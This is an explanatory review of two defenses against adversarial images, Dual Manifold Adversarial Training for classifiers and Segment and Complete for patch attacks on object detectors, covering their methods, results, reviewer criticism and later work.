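# Manifold and patch defenses against adversarial images by Soheil Feizi, Rama Chellappa and colleagues

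## Adversarial images and the authors' joint work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the alteration may be too faint for a person to see or as obvious as a sticker on a road sign. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland and Rama Chellappa of Johns Hopkins University, who earlier worked at Maryland, have published two defenses against such images with a small group of colleagues. Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), from 2020, trains an image classifier to better withstand slight alterations spread over the whole image. Segment and Complete (SAC), published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2022, defends against visible patches such as stickers by finding the altered region and blacking it out before the image reaches an object detector.

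### How small pixel changes fool a classifier

A classifier receives a color image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. It turns the list into a score for each possible label. Training uses a loss function, whose value grows as the scores move away from the right label. The gradient of this function shows whether the loss rises or falls, and how steeply, as each of the model's internal weights changes. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls. The gradient can also be computed for the pixel values. An attacker who has a copy of the model can keep the weights fixed, find which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss, and change it that way.

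The changes an attacker may make to an image have to be limited, since anybody can change a classifier's output by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The set of allowed changes is called the threat model. In an L∞ attack, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108, a change that is hard to see. In symbols, the attacker adds a change δ to the image x, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

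The usual attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around the original image, computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, and keeps only its sign. The attacker then moves each value a small step up or down, whichever raises the loss, and returns any value outside the budget to its edge. PGD-50 takes 50 of these steps, recomputing the gradient each time. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one big step, which can be enough to fool an undefended model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that FGSM reduced the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%, though with a large budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

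The same paper gave the standard defense its usual form. Adversarial training (AT) means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns, which amounts to one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and E for an average over the data. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of that worst-case loss low (the outer minimum). If the true inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD finds only a high point of the loss, with no proof that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the losses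 it reached were similar, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

In their own results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, AT lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε at 8, the network trained with AT reached 45.8%. Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still lists performance trade-offs among its four major challenges.

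AT also prepares a model mainly for the kind of attack it trained on. The digit classifier held up to the budget of 0.3 used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply shortly beyond that. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, the NeurIPS 2020 paper that introduced DMAT, Lin, Lau and colleagues point out that models trained only on small pixel changes remain vulnerable to slight color shifts and image filtering, and that an attacker need not follow the defender's threat model. They set out to fix both the lost accuracy and the poor protection against unseen attacks.

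### The image manifold and the attacks that stay on it

Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel arrays, and that part is called the image manifold, though mathematicians use the word more strictly. For example, a 28-by-28 grid filled with random grey values will look like static and practically never like a digit. Nobody can write down the manifold for photographs, so researchers approximate it with a generative model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns a short vector of numbers, the image's latent code, into an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator trains against it. The images the generator can produce are then treated as the manifold.

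An on-manifold attack changes an image's latent code, and the generator produces a new image from the changed code. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, did this with handwritten characters and items of clothing, giving each image a code z of ten numbers. They then searched for a small change ζ to the code that would raise the classifier's loss on the resulting image G(z + ζ), with no entry of ζ larger in magnitude than a limit η. This is the L∞ attack applied in the much smaller space of latent codes. The images it produced included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar, which a person would still call an 8 and a pullover.

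Ordinary pixel attacks gave Stutz and colleagues images that looked noisy. On an artificial set of letters, for which they knew the manifold exactly, the nearest point on the manifold to a noisy image was almost always the original image. Pixel attacks therefore leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, whereas on-manifold attacks move along it, which is a reason to doubt that training against one would help much against the other. Stutz and colleagues also argued that mistakes on the manifold are ordinary mistakes, of the sort a classifier makes on fresh images, so training on them should raise normal accuracy, and in their experiments it did. However, moving far enough along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and the classifier is then right to change its answer. They dealt with this by using a separate generative model for each class.

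Chellappa's group at Maryland had already used the manifold differently in *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which replaces each incoming image x with a generated image G(z) before classification. It runs gradient descent from several random starting codes to search for the code z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖². The group hoped that the generator G, trained only on clean images, could not reproduce the adversarial noise, so the replacement would remove it. They also expected the search to hinder attackers who needed gradients.

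Defense-GAN did not withstand later attacks. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, last revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched the latent codes for an image within the budget of the original that the classifier got wrong. Such an image is already an output of the generator, so projecting it onto the generator's outputs removes almost none of the perturbation. The Defense-GAN paper had reported 96% accuracy on digits. An earlier attack had reduced this to 55%, and the new one reduced it to 3%.

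Jalal and colleagues then turned their attack into a training method. It searches for pairs of latent codes whose images are close together but which the classifier labels differently, and trains on those pairs alongside ordinary AT. On digits, against attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change, accuracy rose from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%. By 2019, training on the manifold had worked twice, but only on digits, clothing and small faces. Lin and colleagues objected that such images have little texture, and built a dataset, OM-ImageNet, to test whether the approach would work on photographs. DMAT also drops the step that made Defense-GAN fail, so after training, images go straight to the classifier.

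### Object detectors and adversarial patches

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector puts a labeled box around each object in a scene, which is what a self-driving car or a surveillance camera needs. The attack that matters most here is the adversarial patch, a bounded region whose pixels the attacker can set freely. Unlike an L∞ attack, which can change every pixel but only slightly, a patch changes few pixels with no limit on how much. It also works in the physical world, because the attacker can print the patch and stick it on something without access to the camera's data.

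*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which physical patches made detectors miss a stop sign and, in another case, a person. Other patches make detectors mislabel objects or detect things that are not there. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) mentions an attack that cut an ordinary photograph classifier's accuracy to 0% with a square patch covering about 2% of the image.

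A patch in one corner of an image can disturb detections in another, partly because detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about what it is. Each unit in the deeper layers of a neural network also takes input, through earlier layers, from a wide area of the image, so the extreme values inside a patch enter the calculations for much of the scene. Liu and colleagues gave this as their reason for removing the patch outright.

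DMAT does not deal with patches, which Lin and colleagues set aside in a footnote. The two defenses belong to one line of work but address different threat models, so the success of one doesn't show how well the other works.

### Proofs, tests and adaptive attacks

An empirical defense has withstood the attacks its authors thought to try, while a certified defense has a proof that covers every attack in a threat model, known or not. DMAT is empirical, and SAC is mostly empirical, though one of its steps has a conditional guarantee.

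Two of the authors, Levine and Feizi, had worked on certified defenses before. The most successful version of their 2020 patch defense blanks out everything in an image except one vertical strip, classifies what is left, repeats this for every position of the strip, and counts the votes. A patch m pixels wide can touch only m + s − 1 strips of width s. At worst, each of those strips switches its vote from the winning label to a rival, which cuts the lead by two. So if the winner leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes, no patch of that size can change the outcome, wherever it sits. In an image 32 pixels wide, with strips of 4 pixels and a patch of 5, the patch reaches 8 of the 32 strips, and a lead of 17 votes is safe.

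For patches of that size on CIFAR-10, the method certified correct answers on 57.6% of test images, with 83.8% accuracy on normal ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, it certified only 13.9%, and normal accuracy was 44.6%. A leading empirical defense of the time had 71% accuracy on normal images, but Chiang and colleagues had just broken it with an attack that cut its accuracy to 14%, about what the proof guarantees against any patch of that size. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that the proof depends on assumptions about the size and placement of the patch, which may fail when disturbances are irregular or scattered over several regions, as in medical images.

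An empirical defense should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense and aimed at the whole defended system. An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a defended one for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference, including Defense-GAN. Seven appeared strong because they spoiled the gradients that attacks like PGD follow. The three researchers circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. When a defense cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable gradient, they ran the step as normal but computed gradients as though it left the image unchanged. This was accurate enough because the cleaned image resembles the original. AT held up much better, and their attacks did not contradict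 the results its authors had reported.

They also noted that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none exists. Researchers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but this was not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses whose developers had attempted such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and each attack needed tuning by hand. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best one, and this applies to the scores that the DMAT and SAC papers report for their own attacks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower DMAT's scores.

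### The authors and their funding

Wei-An Lin, who had moved from Maryland to Adobe by the time of publication, and Chun Pong Lau of Johns Hopkins were equal first authors of the DMAT paper. Jiang Liu of Johns Hopkins was first author of the SAC paper. Lau, Feizi, Chellappa and Maryland's Alexander Levine worked on both. Liu, Lau and colleagues also wrote *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021), in which they trained several models together so that each learned from the others' predictions as well as from its own adversarial examples.

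Both defenses received funding from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. When it announced the program, DARPA (2019) described existing defenses as built for specific, pre-defined attacks. According to the program page, DARPA's *GARD*, the program aims to develop defenses against broad categories of attack, a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, and more realistic tests. The danger was still largely in the future, and when Georgia Tech announced its own GARD award, it knew of no real-world attack on an object detector.

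By March 2024 the program was winding down. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He praised the program's defenses in general terms without naming DMAT or SAC. GARD's public resources include Armory, a testbed for evaluating defenses, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Liu and colleagues used both to test SAC.

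## Dual Manifold Adversarial Training: attacks in pixels and in latent space

### A dataset with a known manifold

An on-manifold attack starts from an image's latent code, but most photographs have no code from which a generator can reproduce them exactly. A change in a classifier's accuracy could therefore come from the attack or from the imperfect reconstruction. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each photograph with the generator's closest reconstruction and using the reconstructions as their dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet).

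They began with Mixed-10, which sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, and selected 69,480 images for training and another 7,200 for testing by hand. On the training images they trained a StyleGAN, a GAN that works in two stages. A mapping network turns random numbers into a style code w, and a synthesis network g turns the style code into an image. Normally the same style code feeds every layer of g. The group used an extended latent space, W+, in which each layer receives a code of its own, because the extra freedom makes a given photograph easier to match. For each photograph x they then searched for the best code:

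$$w = \arg\min_{w'}\; \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w'), x) + \|g(w') - x\|_1$$

The L1 term adds up the differences between pixel values. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares a trained neural network's representations of the two images, and it tracks human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. The search weighted the two terms differently, but the formula omits the weights. For every image, the dataset contains the code, the reconstruction, the original photograph and the label.

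Lin and colleagues call the manifold of this dataset "exact" because every image in it is g(w) for a known w. The manifold is exact only relative to the generator, StyleGAN, which may not capture everything real photographs can contain. Any detail that g failed to reproduce is missing from OM-ImageNet.

### Training against both attacks at once

Before combining the two kinds of attack, the group trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, against each alone. The pixel budget was 4/255, or 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and each entry of the latent code could change by up to 0.02. On-manifold training alone raised accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) from 74.72% to 78.10%, but accuracy under PGD-50 was only 0.25%. Ordinary AT reached 38.88% under PGD-50 but only 7.23% under OM-PGD-50, the same 50-step attack run on latent codes. One would expect these results if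 pixel attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, as Stutz and colleagues had found for letters.

DMAT adds the two worst-case losses together:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \left\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < 4/255} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < 0.02} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),\, y_i\big) \right\}$$

Here f is the classifier with weights θ, δ is a change to the pixels and λ is a change to the latent code. Each training step starts with a batch of labeled codes, which the generator turns into images. PGD takes five steps on the pixels of each image, giving a slightly noisy copy. It also takes five steps on each code w, using the gradient of the loss passed back through the classifier and then the generator. The generator turns the changed code into a new image. The training step then adds the classifier's losses on the two altered versions of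 each image and adjusts θ to lower the sum, leaving the generator unchanged.

DMAT adds computation only during training, when every step includes a second attack that runs through a StyleGAN. The classifier runs without the generator once it is trained.

### Results on OM-ImageNet

Lin and colleagues tested the classifiers on the attacks used in training, with 50 steps instead of five, and on seven others that none of the classifiers had trained on. Some of these, such as Fog and Snow, imitate weather. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG works through image compression. L2 limits the overall size of the pixel change, so the attacker can change some pixels by much more than others. The group left out the most extreme strengths used by the designers of these attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

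| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | OM-PGD-50 | Fog | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| AT | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 | 41.98 |
| On-manifold AT | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 | 5.92 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 | 51.36 |

DMAT kept nearly all the clean accuracy of on-manifold training and scored about one point below AT under PGD-50. The gap grew to two points (36.66% against 38.80%) when the group counted an image as lost if any of three pixel attacks fooled the classifier. DMAT beat AT on all seven unseen attacks, by margins ranging from 1.2 points on Gabor, which adds a striped texture, to 12 points on Fog. The L2 result is the most interesting, because on-manifold training alone was almost useless there, yet adding it to AT raised accuracy by more than nine points. The protection is still partial, since Fog fooled the DMAT classifier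 on about two thirds of the images and JPEG on six in seven.

DMAT also works with TRADES, a variant of AT that trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the classifier's output changes under attack. The penalty's weight, here 6, controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. DMAT's version adds a second penalty for changes under the latent attack. Compared with plain TRADES, it raised accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17% on clean images, from 18.14% to 30.64% under Fog and from 46.36% to 55.09% under L2. Accuracy fell from 46.06% to 42.57% under PGD-50 and by about one point each under Snow and Gabor.

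### From reconstructions to photographs

A useful classifier has to work on real photographs, not just StyleGAN reconstructions, so the group also tested the trained classifiers on the original photographs behind the test images. The normally trained classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 74.72% to 67.21%, which suggests that it relied on quirks of the generator. DMAT's accuracy fell only to 74.72%, still above AT's 71.08%.

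Most of DMAT's advantage on unseen attacks carried over to photographs. It scored higher than AT on Fog (36.25% against 23.28%), Snow (50.56% against 45.88%), Elastic (54.14% against 46.72%), JPEG (13.29% against 9.00%) and L2 (48.42% against 39.72%). AT scored higher under PGD-50 (37.32% against 34.63%) and, by less than a point, on Gabor. The scores for L1, an attack related to L2 that limits the sum of the changes, add no further evidence. Lin and colleagues' L1 scores for photographs match those for OM-ImageNet to the second decimal for every defended classifier, which looks like a copying error.

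However, these photographs are an easy case because they come from the same collection as StyleGAN's training images, and neither AT nor DMAT had trained on real photographs. In practice, the alternative to DMAT is AT on the photographs themselves, with all their detail, but the 2020 paper does not include that comparison.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its four reviews. One reviewer asked whether the gains came from the manifold, since DMAT trains on two kinds of attack and AT on only one, and any second kind might have helped. The reviewer suggested comparing DMAT with AT plus rotations, or with AT on several kinds of pixel attack. The reviews include comments on the reply from Lin and colleagues, but none mentions an answer to this question, and the published paper has no such comparison. This is the most serious gap in the evidence,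 because the paper's explanation of its results depends on the gains coming from the manifold.

Two reviewers objected to the word "exact". One pointed out that the search for w optimizes a rule-of-thumb measure of closeness and must lose information about the photographs. This reviewer also asked why test photographs from the same source would lie off the manifold of the training photographs if the generator had really captured it. The authors replied that by manifold they meant a low-dimensional representation of the data. The reviewer accepted the definition but thought it left the results on photographs unexplained, while the other reviewer thanked the authors for the clarification.

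For practical use, the authors proposed projecting ordinary training images onto a learned manifold, as they had done for OM-ImageNet. A reviewer found this weak and asked for a comparison with AT on the full, unprojected training set. An additional experiment in the reply did not convince the reviewers, three of whom complained that the attacker did not know that the defense projected images.

Another reviewer worried that the latent attack might partly exploit odd behavior of the generator, which a classifier need not withstand. This reviewer raised the score from 5 to 6 after the authors added two more pixel attacks, and called the decision borderline. The reviewer who had questioned the manifold still thought the work was not ready for publication.

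### The 2021 follow-up

Most of the same group soon ran the comparison the reviewer had wanted, though on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained AT on the real images and DMAT on reconstructions from a small GAN, then tested both on real images. They also introduced IJSAT, a successor to DMAT. Lau and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2023.

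IJSAT replaces the GAN with a normalizing flow, a generative model made entirely of reversible steps. Running the flow G backwards on an image x gives a code, and running it forwards on that code returns exactly x, so every image has an exact code. This changes the manifold, because a flow's code has as many numbers as the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10) and even static has a code. Only the size of the change to the code now limits the attack, which no longer has to stay within the narrow range of images a GAN can produce.

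DMAT makes two altered images, one for each attack. IJSAT's joint space attack makes one image with both changes in it:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\lambda}\; L\big(f_\theta(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

IJSAT also uses mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Earlier work had attacked the images first and blended them afterwards, which can weaken the attack, so Lau and colleagues blended first. Accuracy barely changed under AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four varied attacks. It was 47.47% with the joint attack alone and 47.58% with full IJSAT.

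The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8/255. "DMAT with flow" comes from the paper's appendix, where Lau and colleagues replaced DMAT's GAN with a flow model.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.15 | 44.71 | 45.16 | 26.71 | 18.75 |
| DMAT | 82.77 | 34.08 | 56.72 | 38.42 | 28.60 |
| DMAT with flow | 86.49 | 43.37 | 59.71 | 26.75 | 18.80 |
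| TRADES | 82.86 | 48.87 | 54.73 | 32.55 | 22.72 |
| IJSAT | 83.16 | 47.58 | 59.74 | 30.01 | 23.18 |

Under AutoAttack, DMAT's accuracy was more than ten points below AT's, and DMAT no longer had an advantage in clean accuracy. A 20-step PGD attack showed a smaller gap, with DMAT at 45.01% and AT at 49.85%. The OM-ImageNet tests relied on PGD and similar attacks, and neither paper reports AutoAttack results on that dataset, so DMAT's near-tie with AT there may overstate its robustness.

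Lau and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the GAN, whose reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images differ visibly from the originals. The appendix experiment supports this explanation. When a flow replaced the GAN and made the manifold exact, DMAT recovered nine of the lost points and had the best clean accuracy in the table. However, its large advantages over AT on JPEG and L2 disappeared, and of its gains on unseen attacks, only the one on Elastic remained. Lau and colleagues concluded that the JPEG and L2 gains had come from the inexact reconstructions, which fits poorly with the original explanation that knowledge of the manifold provides the protection.

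A second comparison ran the joint attack once with a GAN and once with a flow. Using the flow instead of the GAN raised clean accuracy from 76.43% to 82.75% and AutoAttack accuracy from 43.10% to 47.47%. Accuracy against L2 attacks was again higher with the GAN, but this time accuracy against JPEG attacks was higher with the flow. The inexact reconstructions may therefore explain the L2 gain more reliably than the JPEG gain.

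On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in a hundred classes, DMAT with a GAN was more accurate than AT on clean images but less accurate under every attack, including Elastic, JPEG and L2.

The group also tested whether IJSAT's results came from a larger total change per image. Doubling the pixel budget in ordinary AT brought AutoAttack accuracy to 47.32%, about the same as with the joint attack, and gave better scores than IJSAT on JPEG and L2. But clean accuracy fell to 68.91%, so the joint attack's main benefit is that it reduces clean accuracy much less. TRADES needs no generative model and had the best AutoAttack score, and IJSAT's average over all the tests was only 0.12 points higher.

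On OM-ImageNet, where codes already existed for every image, IJSAT beat DMAT on every attack (50.85% to 37.86% under PGD-50, for example) but lost four points of clean accuracy. The same tests provide some evidence of how much the results change from run to run, which the fourth NeurIPS reviewer had asked about. Lau and colleagues reported 26.86% for plain TRADES on Fog, while the 2020 paper reported 18.14%. The settings may have differed, but the gap is larger than five of DMAT's seven gains over AT on unseen attacks.

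### Where the idea stands now

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. One CIFAR-10 classifier studied in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reached 71.07% with the same pixel budget of 8/255. It came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models there still rely on adversarial training. Generative models now contribute differently, through diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. These supply extra training images, and the paper found that their internal representations can also guide the classifier's training.

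Other researchers have gone back to cleaning images before classification, as Defense-GAN did. In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) put an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, in front of the classifier both during and after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.45% to 82.20%, almost the same as the clean accuracy of 82.34%. But the result holds only while the attacker doesn't know about the autoencoder, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the 82.20% is not a score under an adaptive attack and can't be compared with DMAT's. They suggest keeping spare autoencoders to swap in. When they used attack images made on a different classifier, accuracy rose by at most about five points and in several cases fell slightly.

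Diffusion models can also clean images, and some of this work directly targets unseen attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports scores of 65.11% on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2. These scores depend heavily on the attack. In tests for *TARO* (2026), an attack designed to defeat diffusion-based cleaning reduced two standard versions of the defense to 0.0%, while the paper's own method did much better.

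On-manifold training has also helped detect AI-generated images. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), researchers changed the starting noise of an image generator to produce fakes that a detector missed, then trained the detector on them. Its average score rose from 79.19 to 94.63, while training on pixel attacks gave much smaller gains. Like the clean-accuracy results of Stutz and colleagues, this is an improvement in handling new images more than in resisting an attacker.

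Work by Salvatore and colleagues suggests why it has been hard to base a defense on the manifold. They measured in how many independent directions images vary when a classifier assigns them to the same class with more than 90% confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 directions. Because the region of confidently classified images extends in almost every direction, it passes close to every image, and a small change can move an image into it. Across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250.

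This would also explain the 0.25% that on-manifold training scored under PGD-50. Changing latent codes trains the classifier only in the few directions in which realistic images vary, not in the thousands of others. Salvatore and colleagues think robustness will require shrinking these regions to roughly the dimension of real image classes. None of the classifiers they studied was trained with that explicit goal.

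## How Segment and Complete finds and removes a patch

Because SAC changes only the image, it can protect a detector that is already trained. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), a prevailing defense against physical attacks is to locate patches and then mask or repaint them. Some of these methods look for a fixed sign of a patch, such as steep changes between neighboring pixels. Liu and colleagues instead trained a network to find patches and added a second step to make up for its mistakes.

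### From image to detections

Suppose a street photograph contains a square patch, 100 pixels on a side, that stops a detector from finding a pedestrian. SAC first runs the photograph through a patch segmenter, a network that gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a patch. The segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then expands it to label individual pixels. SAC sets every pixel that scores above 0.5 to one and the rest to zero, which gives a raw mask the size of the photograph.

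The raw mask may have holes and stray marks, especially if the attacker has also tried to fool the segmenter. Shape completion therefore compares it with every position that a square patch could occupy, and masks the whole of each square that matches closely enough. SAC then blacks out the masked area:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \hat{M})$$

Here x is the photograph, M̂ is the final mask and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so masked pixels become zero and the others keep their values. The detector processes the result like any other image. If the segmenter marks nothing, the photograph reaches the detector unchanged. In most experiments, Liu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a common detector that proposes regions likely to contain objects and then labels them.

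### Training the segmenter

The first training stage used attacks generated in advance on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and overhead images from xView. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues made 55,000 attacked images, using PGD to find 100-by-100 patches that raised the detector's loss. They trained the segmenter on 50,000 and kept 5,000 to check its progress. The correct output for each image is a mask with ones where the patch lies, and the loss (binary cross-entropy) increases as the segmenter's pixel scores move further from that mask. During training, they swapped each attacked image for its clean original with 30% probability, so the segmenter would also learn to leave normal images alone. This stage took about three hours on one graphics processor.

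A segmenter trained only this way has seen patches designed to fool the detector, but none designed to fool the segmenter. The second stage, self adversarial training, supplies those:

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P}\; L\big(PS_\theta(A(x, l, P)),\, M\big)$$

PS is the segmenter with weights θ, and A(x, l, P) is the image x with patch P pasted at location l. M is the true mask and L is the same loss as before. PGD takes 200 steps to search for a patch that makes the segmenter's mask as inaccurate as possible. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss, with 70% of the weight on attacked images and 30% on clean ones.

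This stage doesn't need object labels, because the U-Net learns only to predict the patch's mask, which is known from where the patch was pasted. It doesn't need the detector either, because the formula doesn't include the detector's loss. Training is also faster, since the gradients pass only through the U-Net, which is much smaller than the detector. One pass through COCO took about eight hours on ten GPUs. Ordinary AT of the detector took about 32 hours per pass on the same machine, with only 30 PGD steps per attack.

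The first stage depended on a detector because the ready-made patches were designed to attack one. Even so, Liu and colleagues later used the same segmenter, without retraining it, in front of a different detector, SSD.

*PatchZero* (2022) presents a similar defense, which also blanks out the patches it finds and trains its patch finder in two stages. Its adaptive attacks, however, use gradients from both the patch finder and the model behind it. This is closer to what an informed attacker would do, because a patch that evades the segmenter but leaves the detector working is useless to the attacker. SAC's training patches have to fool only the segmenter, so they can be harder to find than a real attacker's patches, but they may also look different from them.

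Printed patches look different depending on the viewing angle and the light. To find them in the APRICOT photographs, Liu and colleagues trained a larger U-Net on 742 of the images, in which annotators had outlined the patches by hand.

### The shape completion rule

The Hamming distance between two masks is the number of pixels at which they differ. Let M̂_PS be the raw mask, and let M^{s,(i,j)} be the mask of an s-by-s square whose upper-left corner is at pixel (i, j). Shape completion masks every square for which

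$$\frac{d_H\big(\hat{M}_{PS},\, M^{s,(i,j)}\big)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

The distance is the number of unmarked pixels inside the square plus the number of marked pixels outside it. Dividing by s² gives this as a fraction of the square's area, and γ is the largest fraction the rule allows.

If the raw mask differs from the true patch mask at no more than γs² pixels, the true patch is one of the squares that pass the test. The rule masks every square that passes, so it is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. No smaller mask could guarantee this, because any square that passes might be the real patch.

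The 100-by-100 patch in the street photograph has 10,000 pixels. If the segmenter misses 2,000 of them and wrongly marks 500 pixels elsewhere, the distance is 2,500 and the ratio is 0.25. With γ at 0.37, the true square passes and the mask covers the whole patch, including the 2,000 missed pixels. With γ at 0.1, complete coverage is not guaranteed, and no 100-by-100 square can pass. The segmenter marked only 8,500 pixels in total, so any such square contains at least 1,500 unmarked pixels, and the rule allows only 1,000.

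Because the rule is cautious, it also masks some of the image around the patch. Suppose the segmenter marks a 100-by-100-pixel patch perfectly and γ is 0.1. A square shifted sideways by k pixels includes 100k unmarked pixels and leaves out 100k marked ones, so its ratio is 200k/10,000, or k/50. Squares shifted by up to 5 pixels therefore pass too. Together with the diagonal shifts that pass, they increase the masked area from 10,000 pixels to 12,040, about a fifth more than the patch.

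Liu and colleagues use running sums to avoid checking every square pixel by pixel, which would be slow because a 100-by-100 square fits into a 500-by-500 image in about 160,000 places. They build a table that gives, for each pixel, the number of marked pixels in the rectangle between it and the image's upper-left corner. Four entries of this table give I, the number of marked pixels inside any square. If N is the number of marked pixels in the whole image, the Hamming distance is s² + N − 2I. A second table, built in the same way from the squares that pass, shows which pixels lie in at least one of them. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

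### Unknown sizes, unknown shapes and the choice of γ

A defender usually won't know how large the patch is, so SAC runs the rule for each size on a list and masks everything that any run masked. The list for xView was 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels, and the COCO list also included 125. The guarantee holds only if the true size is on the list, but a larger square can still cover a patch whose size is missing. For example, a 100-by-100 square around a perfectly marked 90-by-90 patch has a ratio of 0.19, so it passes when the threshold is 0.37.

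For patches that may not be square, SAC combines the completed mask with the raw mask, so it removes at least everything the segmenter found. The guarantee doesn't extend to non-square patches, because the true patch is not among the squares SAC tests. Liu and colleagues noticed that the masked region could be larger than the patch, since SAC was covering a circle or an ellipse with squares.

That leaves γ. If it is too low, no square passes and the patch stays in the image. If it is too high, the rule blacks out a large area. At γ = 1 it would mask the entire image even when the segmenter had marked nothing, because an empty mask differs from any square at exactly s² pixels. SAC therefore tries up to 15 values in turn:

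$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 15$$

The sequence starts at 0.1, 0.37, 0.56 and 0.69, and ends at 0.994. SAC stops at the first value at which a square of any listed size passes, and uses the resulting mask. If all 15 values give an empty mask, it treats the image as having no patch. In the example with a ratio of 0.25, no square passes at 0.1 but one does at 0.37, so the search stops there.

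Liu and colleagues chose the constants by testing 48 combinations on 200 xView images under an adaptive attack. They compared mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of how well a detector identifies and locates objects. Against 100-by-100 patches, mAP ranged from 12.1% to 17.9%, and the chosen combination scored 17.5%. On clean images, mAP was about 23% for every combination. The lowest scores came from searches that stopped before γ reached 0.7, which suggests that under attack the raw mask often didn't match any square well.

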